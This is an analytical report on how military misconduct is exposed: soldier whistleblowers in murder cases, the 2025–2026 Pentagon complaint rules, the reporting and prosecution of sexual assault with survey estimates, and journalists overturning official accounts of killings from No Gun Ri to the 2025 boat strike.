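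Watt did not trust his chain of command and feared that the killers might shoot him. He asked to see a combat-stress team, army mental health staff in the field, and told them about the murders on 23 June, a little over three months after they happened. The whistleblower law names criminal investigators as recipients of reports, but not counsellors. Watt soon repeated his account to criminal investigators. Darby had also gone straight to criminal investigators with the Abu Ghraib photographs. The army announced an investigation within a week of Watt's first report, and the FBI arrested Green in North Carolina on 30 June.

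Three of the soldiers received sentences of 90 to 110 years, with the possibility of parole after ten. A federal court sentenced Green to life without parole. Another soldier, who had known of the plan and stayed behind with a radio, received 27 months. Yribe left the army with an other-than-honourable discharge.

The army acted at once on Watt's report, although he had no photographs and had witnessed nothing. This weakens the idea that it needed pictures before it would believe Darby. In both cases a soldier reported to someone who was not responsible for the platoon. But Watt learned of the murders only because a confession had passed between friends. For three months the only people who knew were the killers, a lookout and a sergeant who said nothing, so a hotline would not have helped.

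### Maywand

In early 2010 a group of soldiers led by Staff Sergeant Calvin Gibbs began killing unarmed Afghans in the Maywand district of southern Afghanistan and planting weapons on the bodies to make the killings look like combat. They killed their first victim, a teenager named Gul Mudin, on 15 January.

Specialist Adam Winfield, a member of the platoon, told his parents about the murder over Facebook on 14 February. He wrote that others were planning another, and that he was afraid of what would happen if he reported it. His father, Christopher, started phoning the same day. He left a message on an inspector general's hotline, which takes complaints from the public as well as from soldiers. He also called a senator's office, the army's criminal investigators, and the headquarters of the unit's home base in Washington state. A sergeant there told him that the army could do little unless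 his son was willing to report the matter to his superiors in Afghanistan.

Nobody followed up on the call. It was a Sunday, and the man on duty seems to have treated it as a family worrying about its son. The soldiers killed a second man eight days later and a third on 2 May. Winfield was present at the third killing and later pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter.

The army learned of the murders in May by accident. Another private, Justin Stoner, had complained that soldiers were smoking hashish in his room, and several of them beat him for it. When investigators asked him about the beating, he told them about the killings. The army charged the first soldier in June. Gibbs received a life sentence with the possibility of parole after ten years. Another killer, Jeremy Morlock, received 24 years after agreeing to testify, and Winfield received three years.

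The warning never reached anyone with the power to act on it. Christopher Winfield had a credible source and a warning about the next murder, and he called the right offices. But the sergeant wanted his son to report it to the chain of command, which the son was afraid to do. His fear seems reasonable, since Stoner was beaten after complaining only about drugs.

### New rules for complaints

On 30 September 2025 Hegseth told several hundred generals and admirals that there would be "[n]o more frivolous complaints, no more anonymous complaints, no more repeat complaints" (ABC News, 2025). He signed eleven memos that day, and the one on inspectors general changed how the services handle administrative complaints. The Pentagon published the memos as one file, which opens with the Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025).

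- Staff must judge within seven duty days whether a complaint is credible, then either close it or open an investigation.
- Complaints about events more than a year old are not credible without "new compelling evidence", and neither are repeats that add no new facts.
- Investigators must write every 14 days to the complainant, the accused and the accused's commander, with the expected completion date and next steps.
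- An open investigation should not normally hold up a promotion or a posting.
- The services must keep records on people who complain repeatedly without credible evidence, and should explore using AI, with human oversight, to sort and route complaints.

The memo also warns that false statements are a crime and adds "as permitted by law" to the seven-day rule. It does not mention anonymity, although the Daily Herald's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog* reported that the memo ended it. A separate memo of the same date replaced anonymous reports of discrimination and harassment with confidential ones, and the Army ended anonymous reports of discrimination in August 2026, according to Task & Purpose.

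Hegseth's reason was that complaints had become a weapon against commanders. Reuters' *'Assault on oversight'* (2025) quotes him as saying in a speech that the process put "complainers, ideologues and poor performers in the driver's seat". He had made the argument in more detail that April, about equal-opportunity complaints. He said that an officer accused anonymously or without evidence cannot be promoted, take command or move until the investigation ends, according to a page published by Joint Base San Antonio.

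If the average case takes 541 days, an innocent officer may miss a promotion board, and other officers may decide that enforcing standards is not worth the trouble. Cameron and Gordon's work on one-sided alarms would predict this over-caution. But Hegseth gave no count of frivolous complaints, and one cannot be inferred from the low rate at which investigators uphold reprisal claims.

In November 2025 Robert Garcia and Adam Smith, the senior Democrats on two House committees, replied to the memo in a letter published by House Oversight Democrats (2025). They argued that seven days is too short and conflicts with existing rules, which allow 60 days to review a reprisal complaint. They said that telling the accused about the next steps invites retaliation, witness tampering and the destruction of evidence. They also said that the memo fails to define "frivolous", and that mentioning repeat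 complaints alongside a warning of prosecution will frighten honest people.

The objection about updates seems the strongest, because an accused person with two weeks' notice of the next interview can reach the witness before investigators do. The seven-day limit is easier to defend, since quick decisions help complainants too. Faith Williams of POGO told Nextgov (*Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence*, 2025) that the credibility check and regular updates could be beneficial, but she was bothered by the assumption throughout the memo that complaints were false or malicious.

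Hegseth went further on 6 October 2026, according to *Hegseth orders Pentagon overhaul of inspector-general complaint rules* (2026), a report from J News Network, a local news site in Ohio. Inspectors general would now take up an anonymous complaint only if it alleged fraud, waste or abuse, or gave detailed and believable evidence of a serious offence, a broken law or a grave threat to the public. Hegseth said the change would protect people who report misconduct honestly and stop inquiries based on guesswork, private grudges or hearsay.

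Anonymous accusers risk nothing by lying, so there is a case for asking more of them. But their complaints can also be useful. In June 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general opened an investigation of Major General Antonio Aguto, who had led the American headquarters coordinating aid to Ukraine, after receiving three anonymous complaints in five days (DoD OIG, 2026). Opening it took 12 working days from the first complaint, five more than the services are now allowed.

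The ban on hearsay is harder to reconcile with the murder cases, because Ridenhour, Watt and Christopher Winfield were all passing on what other people had told them. Ridenhour also mailed his letter 378 days after My Lai, which would have missed the new one-year limit by 13 days. An inspector general who received such a letter today would presumably send it to criminal investigators, whom the memo does not cover, and might well count its named witnesses as compelling evidence. Whoever was sorting complaints that week would have seven duty days to make that decision.

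## Reporting sexual assault outside the chain of command

The murders at Mahmudiyah and Maywand came to light when a soldier who had not done the killing told investigators. A sexual assault often has no witness except the victim, who may still share a ship or barracks with the offender. The US armed forces have a separate reporting system for these victims. The Pentagon also surveys service members confidentially, so sexual assault is one of the few kinds of military misconduct for which anyone can estimate how many cases go unreported.

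### When the commander is part of the problem

Reporting through the chain of command fails if the offender is one of the superiors in it. *2025 Workplace Experiences Survey* (Klauberg, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2026) found that 17% of women and 16% of men who had been assaulted in the past year said at least one offender was in their chain of command. More than half said an offender was in their unit. The commander of that unit probably knows both people, and may have promoted one of them or need that person for the next deployment.

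Even a commander who isn't friends with the accused has a reason to hope that the complaint goes away, because superiors judge commanders partly by the discipline of their units. Only reported assaults damage that record, so a commander whom victims trust can look worse than one they are afraid to tell.

### Restricted and unrestricted reports

Since 2005 the Pentagon has let victims choose between two kinds of report. A victim usually starts with a victim advocate or a sexual assault response coordinator, who arranges help. The Department of War's *Appendix B*, the statistical part of its yearly report to Congress, describes what happens next.

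In a restricted report, the victim tells the coordinator, an advocate or a health-care worker in confidence, and can get medical treatment, counselling and legal advice. Nobody informs the commander or opens an investigation, and the coordinator does not record the suspect's name. In an unrestricted report, the case goes to the service's criminal investigators and the commander learns of it. The victim can then ask to move to another unit or base. The commander has five days to answer, and a general or admiral hears appeals. In fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), the services approved 667 of these requests and refused 20.

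By design, a restricted report does not work as a fire alarm, because it never reaches anyone who can punish the offender. The offender may therefore go on to assault someone else. But victims who might have told nobody get care, and some later decide to make their reports unrestricted. Victims made 3,574 restricted reports in fiscal 2025 and converted 598 of them, or 17%.

It is hard to tell how many victims who kept their reports confidential would have gone to investigators without that option. Restricted (confidential) and unrestricted reports both grew between 2010 and 2021, which suggests that most restricted reports came from people who would otherwise have kept quiet. Since 2021 unrestricted reports have fallen by 21% while restricted ones have risen by 19%, so some victims may now be choosing confidentiality over an investigation.

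The coordinators used to work under commanders, and many advocates did the job on top of other duties. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Sexual Assault in the Military* (2026) describes a plan, approved in July 2024, to take them out of the command structure and make most of the jobs full-time. Another policy, Safe to Report, is for victims who fear punishment for something they were doing at the time, such as underage drinking. Special trial counsels, the prosecutors who now handle these cases, must find that the victim's misconduct was more than minor before taking it to a court-martial.

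### Matching repeat offenders

Since August 2019, victims who don't want an investigation have been able to enter what they know about the offender in a database called CATCH (Catch a Serial Offender). Investigators at a headquarters, away from the victim's base, compare each entry with the others and with open investigations. If they find a match, response staff tell the victims, who can then decide whether to make an unrestricted report. By 30 September 2025 victims had made 3,571 entries, which produced 203 matches.

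CATCH can help when several victims of the same person stay silent because each thinks nobody will believe her alone. But it needs many entries to work well. If an offender has five victims and each has a 10% chance of making an entry, independently of the others, the chance that two or more name him is only 8%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be 81%. The chance of a match is a little higher in both cases because entries can also match open investigations. Since 2024, people who have made no official report can make an entry too, which should help.

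### Taking prosecution away from commanders

Until the end of 2023, a commander ranked colonel, Navy captain or higher first decided what to do about a serious sexual assault allegation, with advice from a judge advocate. In 2021 an independent review commission appointed by defence secretary Lloyd Austin recommended giving that decision to specialist prosecutors outside the chain of command, and Congress wrote the change into law that December. Special trial counsels, military lawyers whose offices answer to the civilian head of each service, make the decision for offences committed on or after 28 December 2023. They also handle murder, manslaughter and domestic violence and, since January 2025, sexual harassment.

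A special trial counsel can file charges and send them to a court-martial or return the case to the commander. The work began slowly. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Office of Special Trial Counsel releases year in review* reports that the office's counsels filed their first charges under the new powers in June 2024 and held their first trial that September.

Commanders still have considerable power. If a special trial counsel returns a case, the commander can cut the accused's rank or pay, or start discharge proceedings. In *United States v. Kruse*, a domestic violence case, a military appeals judge held that a commander may even send assault charges to trial after a special trial counsel has returned the case (Gross, 2026).

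### Estimating the assaults nobody reports

The Pentagon's Office of People Analytics surveys service members about every two years. It asks whether, in the past 12 months, anyone intentionally did any of five things to them without their consent, ranging from sexual touching to rape. It calls these acts unwanted sexual contact. Between August and November 2025 it invited about 797,000 of the 1.26 million active members, and about 107,000 completed the survey.

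The office then gives each answer a weight. In an example from Klauberg and colleagues, the office samples 10,000 of the Army's 20,000 junior enlisted men. Of these, 7,000 answer the opening questions, 5,000 of them prove eligible, and 3,000 finish. Each man who finishes then counts as

(20,000 ÷ 10,000) × (10,000 ÷ 7,000) × (5,000 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 4.8 men.

The office also adjusts the weights so that the totals match the known make-up of the force. In 2025 it estimated that 4.3% of women and 1.0% of men had been victims, or 9,860 women and 10,632 men. There are slightly more male victims because men far outnumber women in the armed forces.

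The Department of War's *Appendix C* compares these estimates with the number of reports that service members made each year about assaults that occurred during their service.

| Survey year | Women | Men | Estimated victims | Reports | Reports as a share of victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 4.4% | 0.9% | 19,300 | 2,532 | 13% |
| 2012 | 6.1% | 1.2% | 26,000 | 2,828 | 11% |
| 2014 | 4.9% | 0.9% | 20,300 | 4,744 | 23% |
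| 2016 | 4.3% | 0.6% | 14,900 | 4,794 | 32% |
| 2018 | 6.2% | 0.7% | 20,500 | 6,053 | 30% |
| 2021 | 8.4% | 1.5% | 35,900 | 7,260 | 20% |
| 2023 | 6.8% | 1.3% | 29,000 | 7,266 | 25% |
| 2025 | 4.3% | 1.0% | 20,500 | 6,843 | 33% |

The office changed its questions in 2021, and the department warns against comparing later estimates with earlier ones. The new wording may explain some or all of the apparent jump between 2018 and 2021.

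The margin of error from sampling is small. For 2025, the range is 4.0% to 4.6% for the rate among women and 0.9% to 1.1% for the rate among men. If both true rates were at the low end, there would be roughly 18,500 victims and the share reporting would be 37%. If both were at the high end, there would be roughly 21,900 victims and the share would be 31%.

Nonresponse creates a much larger uncertainty, since the weighted response rate was only 14.9%. Weighting corrects for differences in characteristics the Pentagon has on file, such as rank and service, but it cannot fully correct for victims being more or less willing than others to take the survey. The true rate for women would be about 8% if female victims were half as likely as other women to respond, and about 2% if they were twice as likely. The office tests for this kind of bias and says it remains confident in its estimates.

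The same survey gives reason to doubt some of the fall since 2023. The share of women who said they had experienced unwanted sexual contact before joining the military dropped from 8.6% to 6.2%. No military programme can have changed what happened to women before they enlisted. New recruits may account for some of the drop, but a fall of more than a quarter in two years suggests that different people answered the survey, or that women were less willing to disclose an assault on it. Either change would also have lowered the estimate for the past year. *New Pentagon Report Claims Progress* (2026), from the victims' group Protect Our Defenders, warns that fear of reporting, rather than fewer assaults, may explain the lower numbers. Fear of reporting to the authorities would not in itself lower a survey estimate, but fear of disclosing an assault even in confidence would.

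### Why more reports can be good news

The number of reports is the number of victims multiplied by the share of them who report. Between 2012 and 2014 reports rose by 68%, while the number of victims estimated from surveys fell by 22%. The reports alone would have suggested that assaults were becoming more common. The Pentagon therefore wants the survey estimate to fall and the number of reports to rise, as the head of its sexual assault office told reporters in 2025, according to Task & Purpose.

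Comparisons between services can mislead in the same way. In fiscal 2025 the Navy received 6.2 reports per thousand members and the Air Force 5.2. But survey estimates of sexual assault were about twice as high in the Navy, at 5.1% of women and 1.5% of men, compared with 2.8% and 0.7% in the Air Force. The gap in reports was smaller because, by the official measure, 43% of Air Force victims reported and only 26% of Navy victims did.

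The official reporting rate rose from 25% in fiscal 2023 to 33% in fiscal 2025 because the estimated number of victims fell by 29%. Service members made 423 fewer reports in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2023, but news stories such as WOKV's *More troops are reporting unwanted sexual contact, but numbers still fall* presented the higher rate as more troops coming forward. If the estimated number of victims had not changed, the rate would have fallen below 24%.

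The official rate also compares different periods, because the reports include assaults from earlier years of a person's service and the survey question covers only the past 12 months. The survey also asks victims whether they reported their worst incident of the year, which avoids this problem. In 2025, 34% of female victims and 16% of male victims said they had, or about a quarter of all victims. The rates for women and men did not differ significantly from 2023.

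### Why victims stay silent, and what happens to those who report

Among women who did not report, 46% thought nothing would be done, 46% thought the incident was not serious enough, and 44% feared how coworkers or peers would react. Men gave the same three reasons most often. An independent prosecutor might persuade more victims that something will be done, but has little control over how coworkers and peers treat them.

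The fear is reasonable. More than half of those who reported an assault in 2025 said they then suffered some kind of hostile treatment. Respondents were also asked who did it and why, to see whether the treatment would meet the legal criteria for retaliation. By those criteria, 17% of the women and 19% of the men had suffered retaliation. The figure for women was 26% in 2023, so their treatment has improved if the survey is reliable.

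Few of these people report the retaliation. The survey percentages imply roughly 900 cases in a year, but the services and the National Guard received only 57 reports of retaliation in fiscal 2025. Of the 35 people accused in those reports, 22 were superiors in the reporter's own chain of command. The Pentagon's inspector general closed 85 complaints of reprisal or restriction connected with sexual assault reports that year, 63 of them without an investigation, and upheld none. As with complaints from other military whistleblowers, we can't tell from this how many were true, but it gives victims little reason to expect protection.

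### The special trial counsels' results and the commanders' case

In fiscal 2025 the services completed 3,416 cases in which commanders or special trial counsels could consider action against the accused. They had enough evidence for some discipline in 2,220 of these, or 65%, but in 899 of the 2,220 the evidence supported only other misconduct, such as lying to investigators or adultery. The annual report mistakenly gives 65% as the share for the remaining 1,321 cases, in which the evidence supported a sexual assault offence.

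Of those 1,321 cases, 340 led to court-martial charges. Special trial counsels brought the charges in 220 and commanders, who had kept some older cases, in 120. By the end of the year, 201 cases had gone to trial, 51 of the accused had left the service instead of facing trial, and 39 cases had ended in dismissal. Courts convicted 161 of the 201 defendants of at least one offence, though not always sexual assault. Officials notified 72 people convicted of a sexual assault offence that they might have to register as sex offenders. The outcome totals combine cases charged by special trial counsels and by commanders, so they cannot show which group chose better cases.

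Senior officers had resisted the change for years. They argued that commanders are responsible for everything their units do and need the power to send offenders to trial, because troops will listen less to a leader who lacks it. They also predicted that lawyers would prosecute only the cases they expected to win, while a commander might take a difficult case to trial to show the unit that such conduct will not be tolerated. General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior officer, dropped his opposition in 2021 because years of effort under the old system had achieved too little.

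The figures appear to support the prediction about lawyers. In 2016, 59% of the cases that led to discipline for sexual assault involved court-martial charges, and by 2025 only 26% did. But most of the fall happened while commanders were still making the decisions, since the share was already down to 36% in 2023. Taking weak cases to trial is also of doubtful benefit, because it can put both victim and accused through a year of proceedings that end in acquittal.

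The argument about authority seems weaker. Commanders still run the unit and can impose lesser punishments and discharge people. They also gain some protection from accusations of dropping a charge to help a friend, because someone else makes that decision.

Supporters of the change hoped it would restore victims' trust, but there is little evidence so far that it has. In 2025, 65% of men but only 44% of women said they would trust the special trial counsels' office to treat them fairly after an assault. The survey's measure of reporting has not changed. Victims declined to take part in 1% of the cases considered for action in 2025, down from 6% in 2023, but the share of cases that ended without any discipline hardly changed, so the services may now be recording some withdrawals as a lack of evidence.

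Cases are also taking longer. Investigations averaged 150 days in fiscal 2025, up from 100 the year before, and the average time from a report to the end of a court-martial was 408 days. Sexual assault cases may be hard to prove whoever decides them, and two years is a short time to judge a new system.

### Harassment complaints in 2026

Sexual harassment often comes before an assault. Among victims in the 2025 survey, 39% of women and 32% of men said the same offender had sexually harassed them beforehand. Only 6% of those women and 5% of those men had complained about the harassment before the assault. More complaints at that stage might expose some offenders earlier.

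In August 2026 the services began applying Hegseth's limits on anonymous equal-opportunity complaints. The Army's change covers only discrimination and discriminatory harassment, which is narrower than the title of Nieberg's *Army ends anonymous reporting for harassment complaints* (2026) suggests. Soldiers can still report sexual harassment, bullying and hazing anonymously, because separate federal laws cover that misconduct.

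The Army will also shorten the time for making a complaint and give commanders more freedom to dismiss one. These changes give commanders more control over discrimination complaints, two and a half years after they lost control of sexual assault prosecutions. Gary Barthel, a retired Marine officer and military lawyer, told Nieberg that commanders used to investigate because they feared trouble from Congress if they didn't.

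The Navy's change appears to apply to sexual harassment too. Ceder (2026) reports in *Navy restricts process for anonymously reporting harassment and discrimination* that the Navy and Marine Corps will no longer process anonymous allegations as complaints under the Military Equal Opportunity programme, which covers harassment and discrimination. People can still send anonymous allegations, and commanders may still act on them. In the 2025 survey, 16% of women and 20% of men who had complained of sexual harassment said they did so anonymously, so the rule could affect a substantial minority of complaints.

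Both services prefer confidential complaints to anonymous ones. The recipient of a confidential complaint knows who is complaining but normally keeps the name secret, so investigators can ask the complainant questions, which they often cannot do with an anonymous complaint. Victims make thousands of restricted reports each year, so many are willing to use a confidential channel. But those reports go to people whose job is to help victims, and they do not start an investigation. A harassment complaint accuses a colleague, and the Army will reveal the complainant's identity if there is a wider threat to safety or a law or regulation requires it. In the 2025 survey, 64% of men but only 41% of women said they would trust the military to protect their privacy after a sexual assault.

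## Journalists who overturned official accounts of killings

The whistleblower law does not protect a soldier who tells a reporter about a killing, and reporters cannot compel testimony or search a base. But journalists have repeatedly shown that official accounts of killings were false or left out the main facts. This has taken them between 12 days and 49 years.

### Testing an official account

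An official account usually contains something an outsider can check, such as which unit was present or what kind of weapon killed the victims. Survivors often give a conflicting account. Reporters interview them separately, compare details, and then look for soldiers who remember the same things. Photographs and video show wounds and the scene. Aerial or satellite images show whether a crater or a grave is where a witness says it is. Military logs record where units were, and anyone can ask the US government for its records and sue if it refuses. Sources inside the force can confirm a finding or warn a reporter that it is wrong.

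Bullets and missile fragments can identify a weapon, and so the army that probably fired it, but they rarely resolve every dispute about a killing. PBS NewsHour's *Statement of Mutual Understanding* (2001) reports that in 2000 a South Korean forensic team found American bullets at the railway bridge near No Gun Ri, where refugees had died 50 years earlier, and Soviet ammunition nearby. The American bullets supported the survivors' claim that Americans had fired at the bridge. It was unclear from the ammunition whether anyone had fired back, or whether the Soviet rounds came from later fighting.

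| Killing | First official account | What reporters showed | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Gun Ri, July 1950 | No evidence that the accused division was in the area | The division was there, and its veterans described shooting refugees | 49 years | Army inquiry called the killings "not deliberate" |
| Tiger Force, May to November 1967 | None | Army investigators had found crimes by 18 soldiers, and the army had charged nobody | 36 years | New army review |
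| Haditha, 19 November 2005 | A bomb killed 15 civilians | Marines shot civilians in their homes | 4 months | Eight Marines charged, none imprisoned |
| Gardez, 12 February 2010 | Troops found women already bound, gagged and dead | The troops had shot the women | 1 month | Admission and apology, no charges |
| Kabul, 29 August 2021 | A drone destroyed a car carrying a bomb | The driver was an aid worker, and seven children died | 12 days | Admission, no punishment |
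| Caribbean boat, 2 September 2025 | A strike killed 11 drug traffickers | A second strike killed two survivors of the first | 87 days | White House confirmed the second strike |

### No Gun Ri

In late July 1950, a month into the Korean War, American soldiers of the 7th Cavalry Regiment fired on South Korean refugees sheltering under the bridge. Survivors say the shooting lasted three days and followed an attack by American aircraft. They tried to claim compensation in 1960, but a US claims office told them they had missed a deadline. South Korean police later warned one of them to keep quiet. In 1997, after South Korea had become freer, 30 survivors and relatives tried again. The US Armed Forces Claims Service replied that it had no evidence that the 1st Cavalry Division, which included the regiment, had been in the area.

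Sang-hun Choe, an Associated Press (AP) reporter in Seoul, wrote about the claim in April 1998, and colleagues in New York decided to check the American reply. *Digging into history* (Mendoza, 2000) describes how they did it. Randy Herschaft, a researcher, went through declassified records and soon found that the division had been nearby. Martha Mendoza spent weeks plotting map coordinates from unit logs onto 1950 army maps, using one map for each day, and narrowed the search to a few battalions. The team then traced the battalions' veterans through commercial databases and telephoned them without warning. The 34th man they interviewed said he had seen the killings, and it took another 15 interviews to find a second witness.

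Meanwhile, Choe interviewed 24 survivors one by one. The Koreans and the Americans both described bullets ricocheting in the tunnels and people hiding behind bodies. They had spent five decades on opposite sides of the Pacific, so they had little chance to influence each other's accounts.

Orders in the archives also showed that, two days before the shooting began, the division's headquarters had told troops to "[f]ire everyone trying to cross lines" and to use discretion with women and children. The AP story of 29 September 1999, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Associated Press, by Sang-Hun Choe, Charles J. Hanley and Martha Mendoza*, quoted a dozen veterans who had fired or witnessed the shooting.

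Within a day President Clinton ordered the Pentagon to investigate. In January 2001 the two governments agreed that American soldiers had killed or injured "an unconfirmed number" of refugees, but said they had found no evidence of an order to fire. AP kept investigating, and Hanley and Mendoza (2007) reported in *The Massacre at No Gun Ri* that the army's investigators had read a letter from John Muccio, the US ambassador, but left it out of their report. In the letter, dated the day the shooting began, Muccio wrote that a meeting had decided to fire warning shots at refugees approaching from north of the American lines and to shoot those who kept coming. The army said the letter only outlined a proposed policy, which is hard to reconcile with Muccio's statement that "decisions were made".

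In *In the Face of American Amnesia*, Hanley (2015) counts at least 16 documents in which senior officers ordered or authorised the shooting of refugees in the war's early months. By his count, the army's report omitted 14 of them. Hanley is defending his own story, but the army does not deny that it had Muccio's letter. No document proves that an order reached the soldiers at the bridge. The regiment's log for that month, where such an order would probably appear, is missing from the National Archives.

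### Tiger Force

The army had told the public nothing about the Tiger Force killings before the Toledo Blade, an Ohio newspaper, reported them. Between May and November 1967, soldiers in this 45-man platoon of the 101st Airborne Division killed unarmed villagers and prisoners in South Vietnam's Central Highlands. Army records show that they shot or stabbed at least 81 people, and the newspaper's interviews suggest that hundreds died. Commanders knew at the time and warned two soldiers who had tried to stop the killings to keep quiet.

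The army investigated between 1971 and 1975, interviewing 137 witnesses and concluding that 18 soldiers had committed crimes, including murder. The findings went to the offices of the secretary of the army and the secretary of defence, and the Nixon White House received progress reports. The army charged nobody. Four witnesses had linked Lieutenant James Hawkins to killings, but the reason recorded in the file for not prosecuting him was that "no beneficial or constructive results would be derived from criminal prosecution", according to the Toledo Blade's *Ex-officer may face justice for atrocities* (2003). Hawkins rose to major and retired on a pension.

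A former army colonel tipped off *The Toledo Blade*, according to CWA, the journalists' union, and in February 2003 the newspaper obtained 22 pages of classified records. These indicated that atrocities had taken place but were too incomplete to publish on their own. Sussman (2004), in *How The Toledo Blade came to win a Pulitzer*, interviewed the executive editor about the reporting that followed. Two reporters, later joined by a third, worked on the story for more than eight months and spent 16 days in Vietnam finding victims' families. Some witness statements had vanished from the National Archives, so the reporters got them from confidential sources.

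The series began on 19 October 2003 and appears in the Pulitzer Prizes' *The Blade, by Michael D. Sallah, Mitch Weiss and Joe Mahr*. Hawkins admitted to the reporters that he had shot an elderly man and said the man's loud voice might have drawn the enemy. A former sergeant whom investigators had accused of murder wrote that he did not dispute the facts but felt he had a right to kill civilians who would not move to relocation camps.

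The army first said it would not reopen the Tiger Force case, then began a review. When the Toledo Blade asked about progress in 2004, a spokeswoman said she had been too busy dealing with the abuse of prisoners in Iraq to check, according to the paper's *Tiger Force answers still elusive* (2004).

### Haditha

On 19 November 2005 a roadside bomb killed a Marine in Haditha, in western Iraq. Over the next few hours Marines killed 24 Iraqis. The military announced the next day that the bomb had killed 15 civilians as well as the Marine, and that troops had then killed eight insurgents in a gunfight.

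An Iraqi journalism student filmed the morgue and the victims' houses, and gave the video to a local human rights group. In January 2006 Time magazine was asking such groups for cases, because President Bush had just put the number of Iraqi dead at about 30,000. Tim McGirk, Time's reporter, at first refused to believe that Marines were responsible. In Frontline's *The Media Coverage of Haditha*, he explained how the video contradicted the official statement. The women and children were in nightclothes, which Iraqis would not wear in the street. The walls inside the houses had bullet holes, and the outside walls had no shrapnel marks.

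His editors were suspicious of the video too. They asked whether somebody had dubbed the voices, and why one body was badly burned if the victim had been shot. *A Matter of Time*, Robertson's article on the press coverage, describes the ten weeks of work that followed. Haditha was too dangerous for McGirk to visit, so Time brought some witnesses to Baghdad and questioned others by phone and email. The director of the Haditha hospital told the magazine that the victims had obvious bullet wounds and no shrapnel injuries (Time's *Collateral Damage or Civilian Massacre in Haditha?*).

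When McGirk first asked the Marines about the killings, they accused Time of falling for enemy propaganda. On 10 February he gave the video and witness statements to the military's chief spokesman in Baghdad, and four days later the general commanding ground forces ordered an inquiry. The inquiry found that gunfire had killed the civilians. Time published on 19 March.

Brian Rooney, a lawyer for the battalion's commander, told Frontline that there had been no cover-up. He said the battalion had reported deaths from both the bomb and gunfire, and that a public affairs officer had simplified this to the bomb alone. That may well be true, but it means the first internal report already included the gunfire deaths that the public statement attributed to the bomb. Marines had also photographed the scene on the day of the killings, according to The Seattle Times' *Chronology of events at Haditha*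 (2006), and an officer later said he had paid $38,000 in compensation.

The Marine Corps charged eight men, four of them with murder, and later dropped the murder charges. By 2012 the charges against six had been dismissed and a court had acquitted another. The last, the squad leader Frank Wuterich, was on trial for manslaughter when he pleaded guilty to negligent dereliction of duty (JURIST, *Final marine tried in Haditha killings pleads guilty*, 2012). The judge said he could hardly imagine a worse case of that offence and recommended three months in jail. He then opened the plea agreement and found that it ruled out any jail time (MPR News, *Marine to serve no jail time in Iraqi killings*, 2012). Criminal investigators did not reach Haditha until 114 days after the killings, which probably made the cases harder to prosecute.

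The Marines' own photographs stayed secret for much longer. General Michael Hagee, who had commanded the Marine Corps in 2005, later boasted to an oral historian that the press had never got them, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2024). Reporters for The New Yorker requested the pictures and then sued for them (*The Haditha Massacre Photos*, 2024). Two Iraqi men went from house to house in Haditha and collected 17 signatures from victims' relatives who wanted the reporters to have the pictures. The military handed them over in March 2024, more than four years after the request, and the magazine published a selection that August. In December, nearly 13 years after the last trial ended, three members of Congress asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate how the military had handled the case.

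### Gardez and Kabul

On 12 February 2010 American and Afghan troops raided a house near Gardez, in eastern Afghanistan. They killed a police officer, his prosecutor brother and three women, two of them pregnant. NATO announced that its troops had killed insurgents and found the bodies of women who had been tied up and gagged. Jerome Starkey, a reporter for The Times of London, went to the house, and the family told him that the raiders had shot all five. He published their account in March, and NATO called his allegation of a cover-up false.

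On 4 April NATO admitted that its troops had killed the women, and said that soldiers unfamiliar with Afghan burial customs had mistaken cloths tied around the bodies for bindings. This does not explain how the raiders could have failed to suspect that their own gunfire had killed the women. Vice Admiral William McRaven, who commanded the special operations forces involved, visited the family to apologise. Military investigators judged that the troops had followed the rules on using force, and prosecutors charged nobody.

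Journalists overturned the official account of the Kabul strike much faster. On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of the city, a drone fired a missile at a white car that commanders believed was carrying a bomb for the Islamic State. General Mark Milley called it a "righteous strike". It killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine of his relatives. On 10 September the New York Times published security camera footage from Ahmadi's office that showed him and his colleagues loading water containers into the car. Its reporters also found no sign at the site of the strike of the large second explosion that officials had cited as proof of a bomb.

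A week later the Pentagon admitted its mistake. The Air Force's inspector general found no violation of law, and in December the defence secretary decided not to punish anyone. The Times later sued to obtain the military's investigation, which showed that within minutes of the strike analysts had suspected civilian deaths. Within hours they had concluded that children were among the dead, while officials were still publicly describing a successful attack.

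### The second strike on a boat

The American campaign against suspected drug boats began on 2 September 2025 with an attack that, the administration announced, killed all 11 people on board. The Intercept reported that month that some had survived the first strike and died in a follow-up strike, but the story drew little attention until the Washington Post published a fuller version on 28 November. Three people familiar with the operation told the Post that Hegseth had ordered the military to kill the passengers, according to The Independent. The first strike left two men in the water. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, then ordered another strike to comply with Hegseth's instruction, the Post reported.

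Three days later the White House confirmed the second strike but denied that Hegseth had ordered the military to kill everyone on board. It said that Bradley had ordered the second strike and that the order was lawful (Bloomberg Government, *White House Backs Hegseth and Confirms Second Boat Strike*, 2025). Hegseth said he had learned of the second strike only a couple of hours afterwards, and the New York Times reported that he had ordered a strike but not the killing of survivors (Military Times, *Hegseth says he didn't see survivors after first Caribbean strike*, 2025).

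The second strike is therefore established, but it is still unsettled what Hegseth ordered. Two people told AP that the Pentagon knew there were survivors and fired again to sink the boat (Mascaro, *Pentagon knew boat attack left survivors but still launched follow-up strike*). Reporters could not test that explanation as Time tested the statement about Haditha, because nobody on the boat lived to give an interview, no relative could visit the scene, and the military held the full video. The Post depended entirely on people inside the government who were willing to talk. Lawmakers of both parties called for an investigation.

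### What the six cases have in common

In every case somebody inside the force knew the truth, or had strong evidence of it, long before the story came out. Soldiers at No Gun Ri had watched the refugees die, and the army had a finished investigation of Tiger Force in its files. The reporters mostly helped at the later steps of the alarm chain, by taking what insiders and victims knew to people who could no longer ignore it. Tiger Force is the most discouraging example, because a soldier had complained and investigators had confirmed the complaint, but the army did nothing until a newspaper made the case public.

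Most of the stories began with people who wanted to tell what they knew, such as the Korean claimants, the retired colonel or the family near Gardez. But the Haditha story began when Time magazine went looking for civilian deaths in general, much as an inspector on patrol would. Its request brought in a video that might otherwise have stayed with a small Iraqi organisation.

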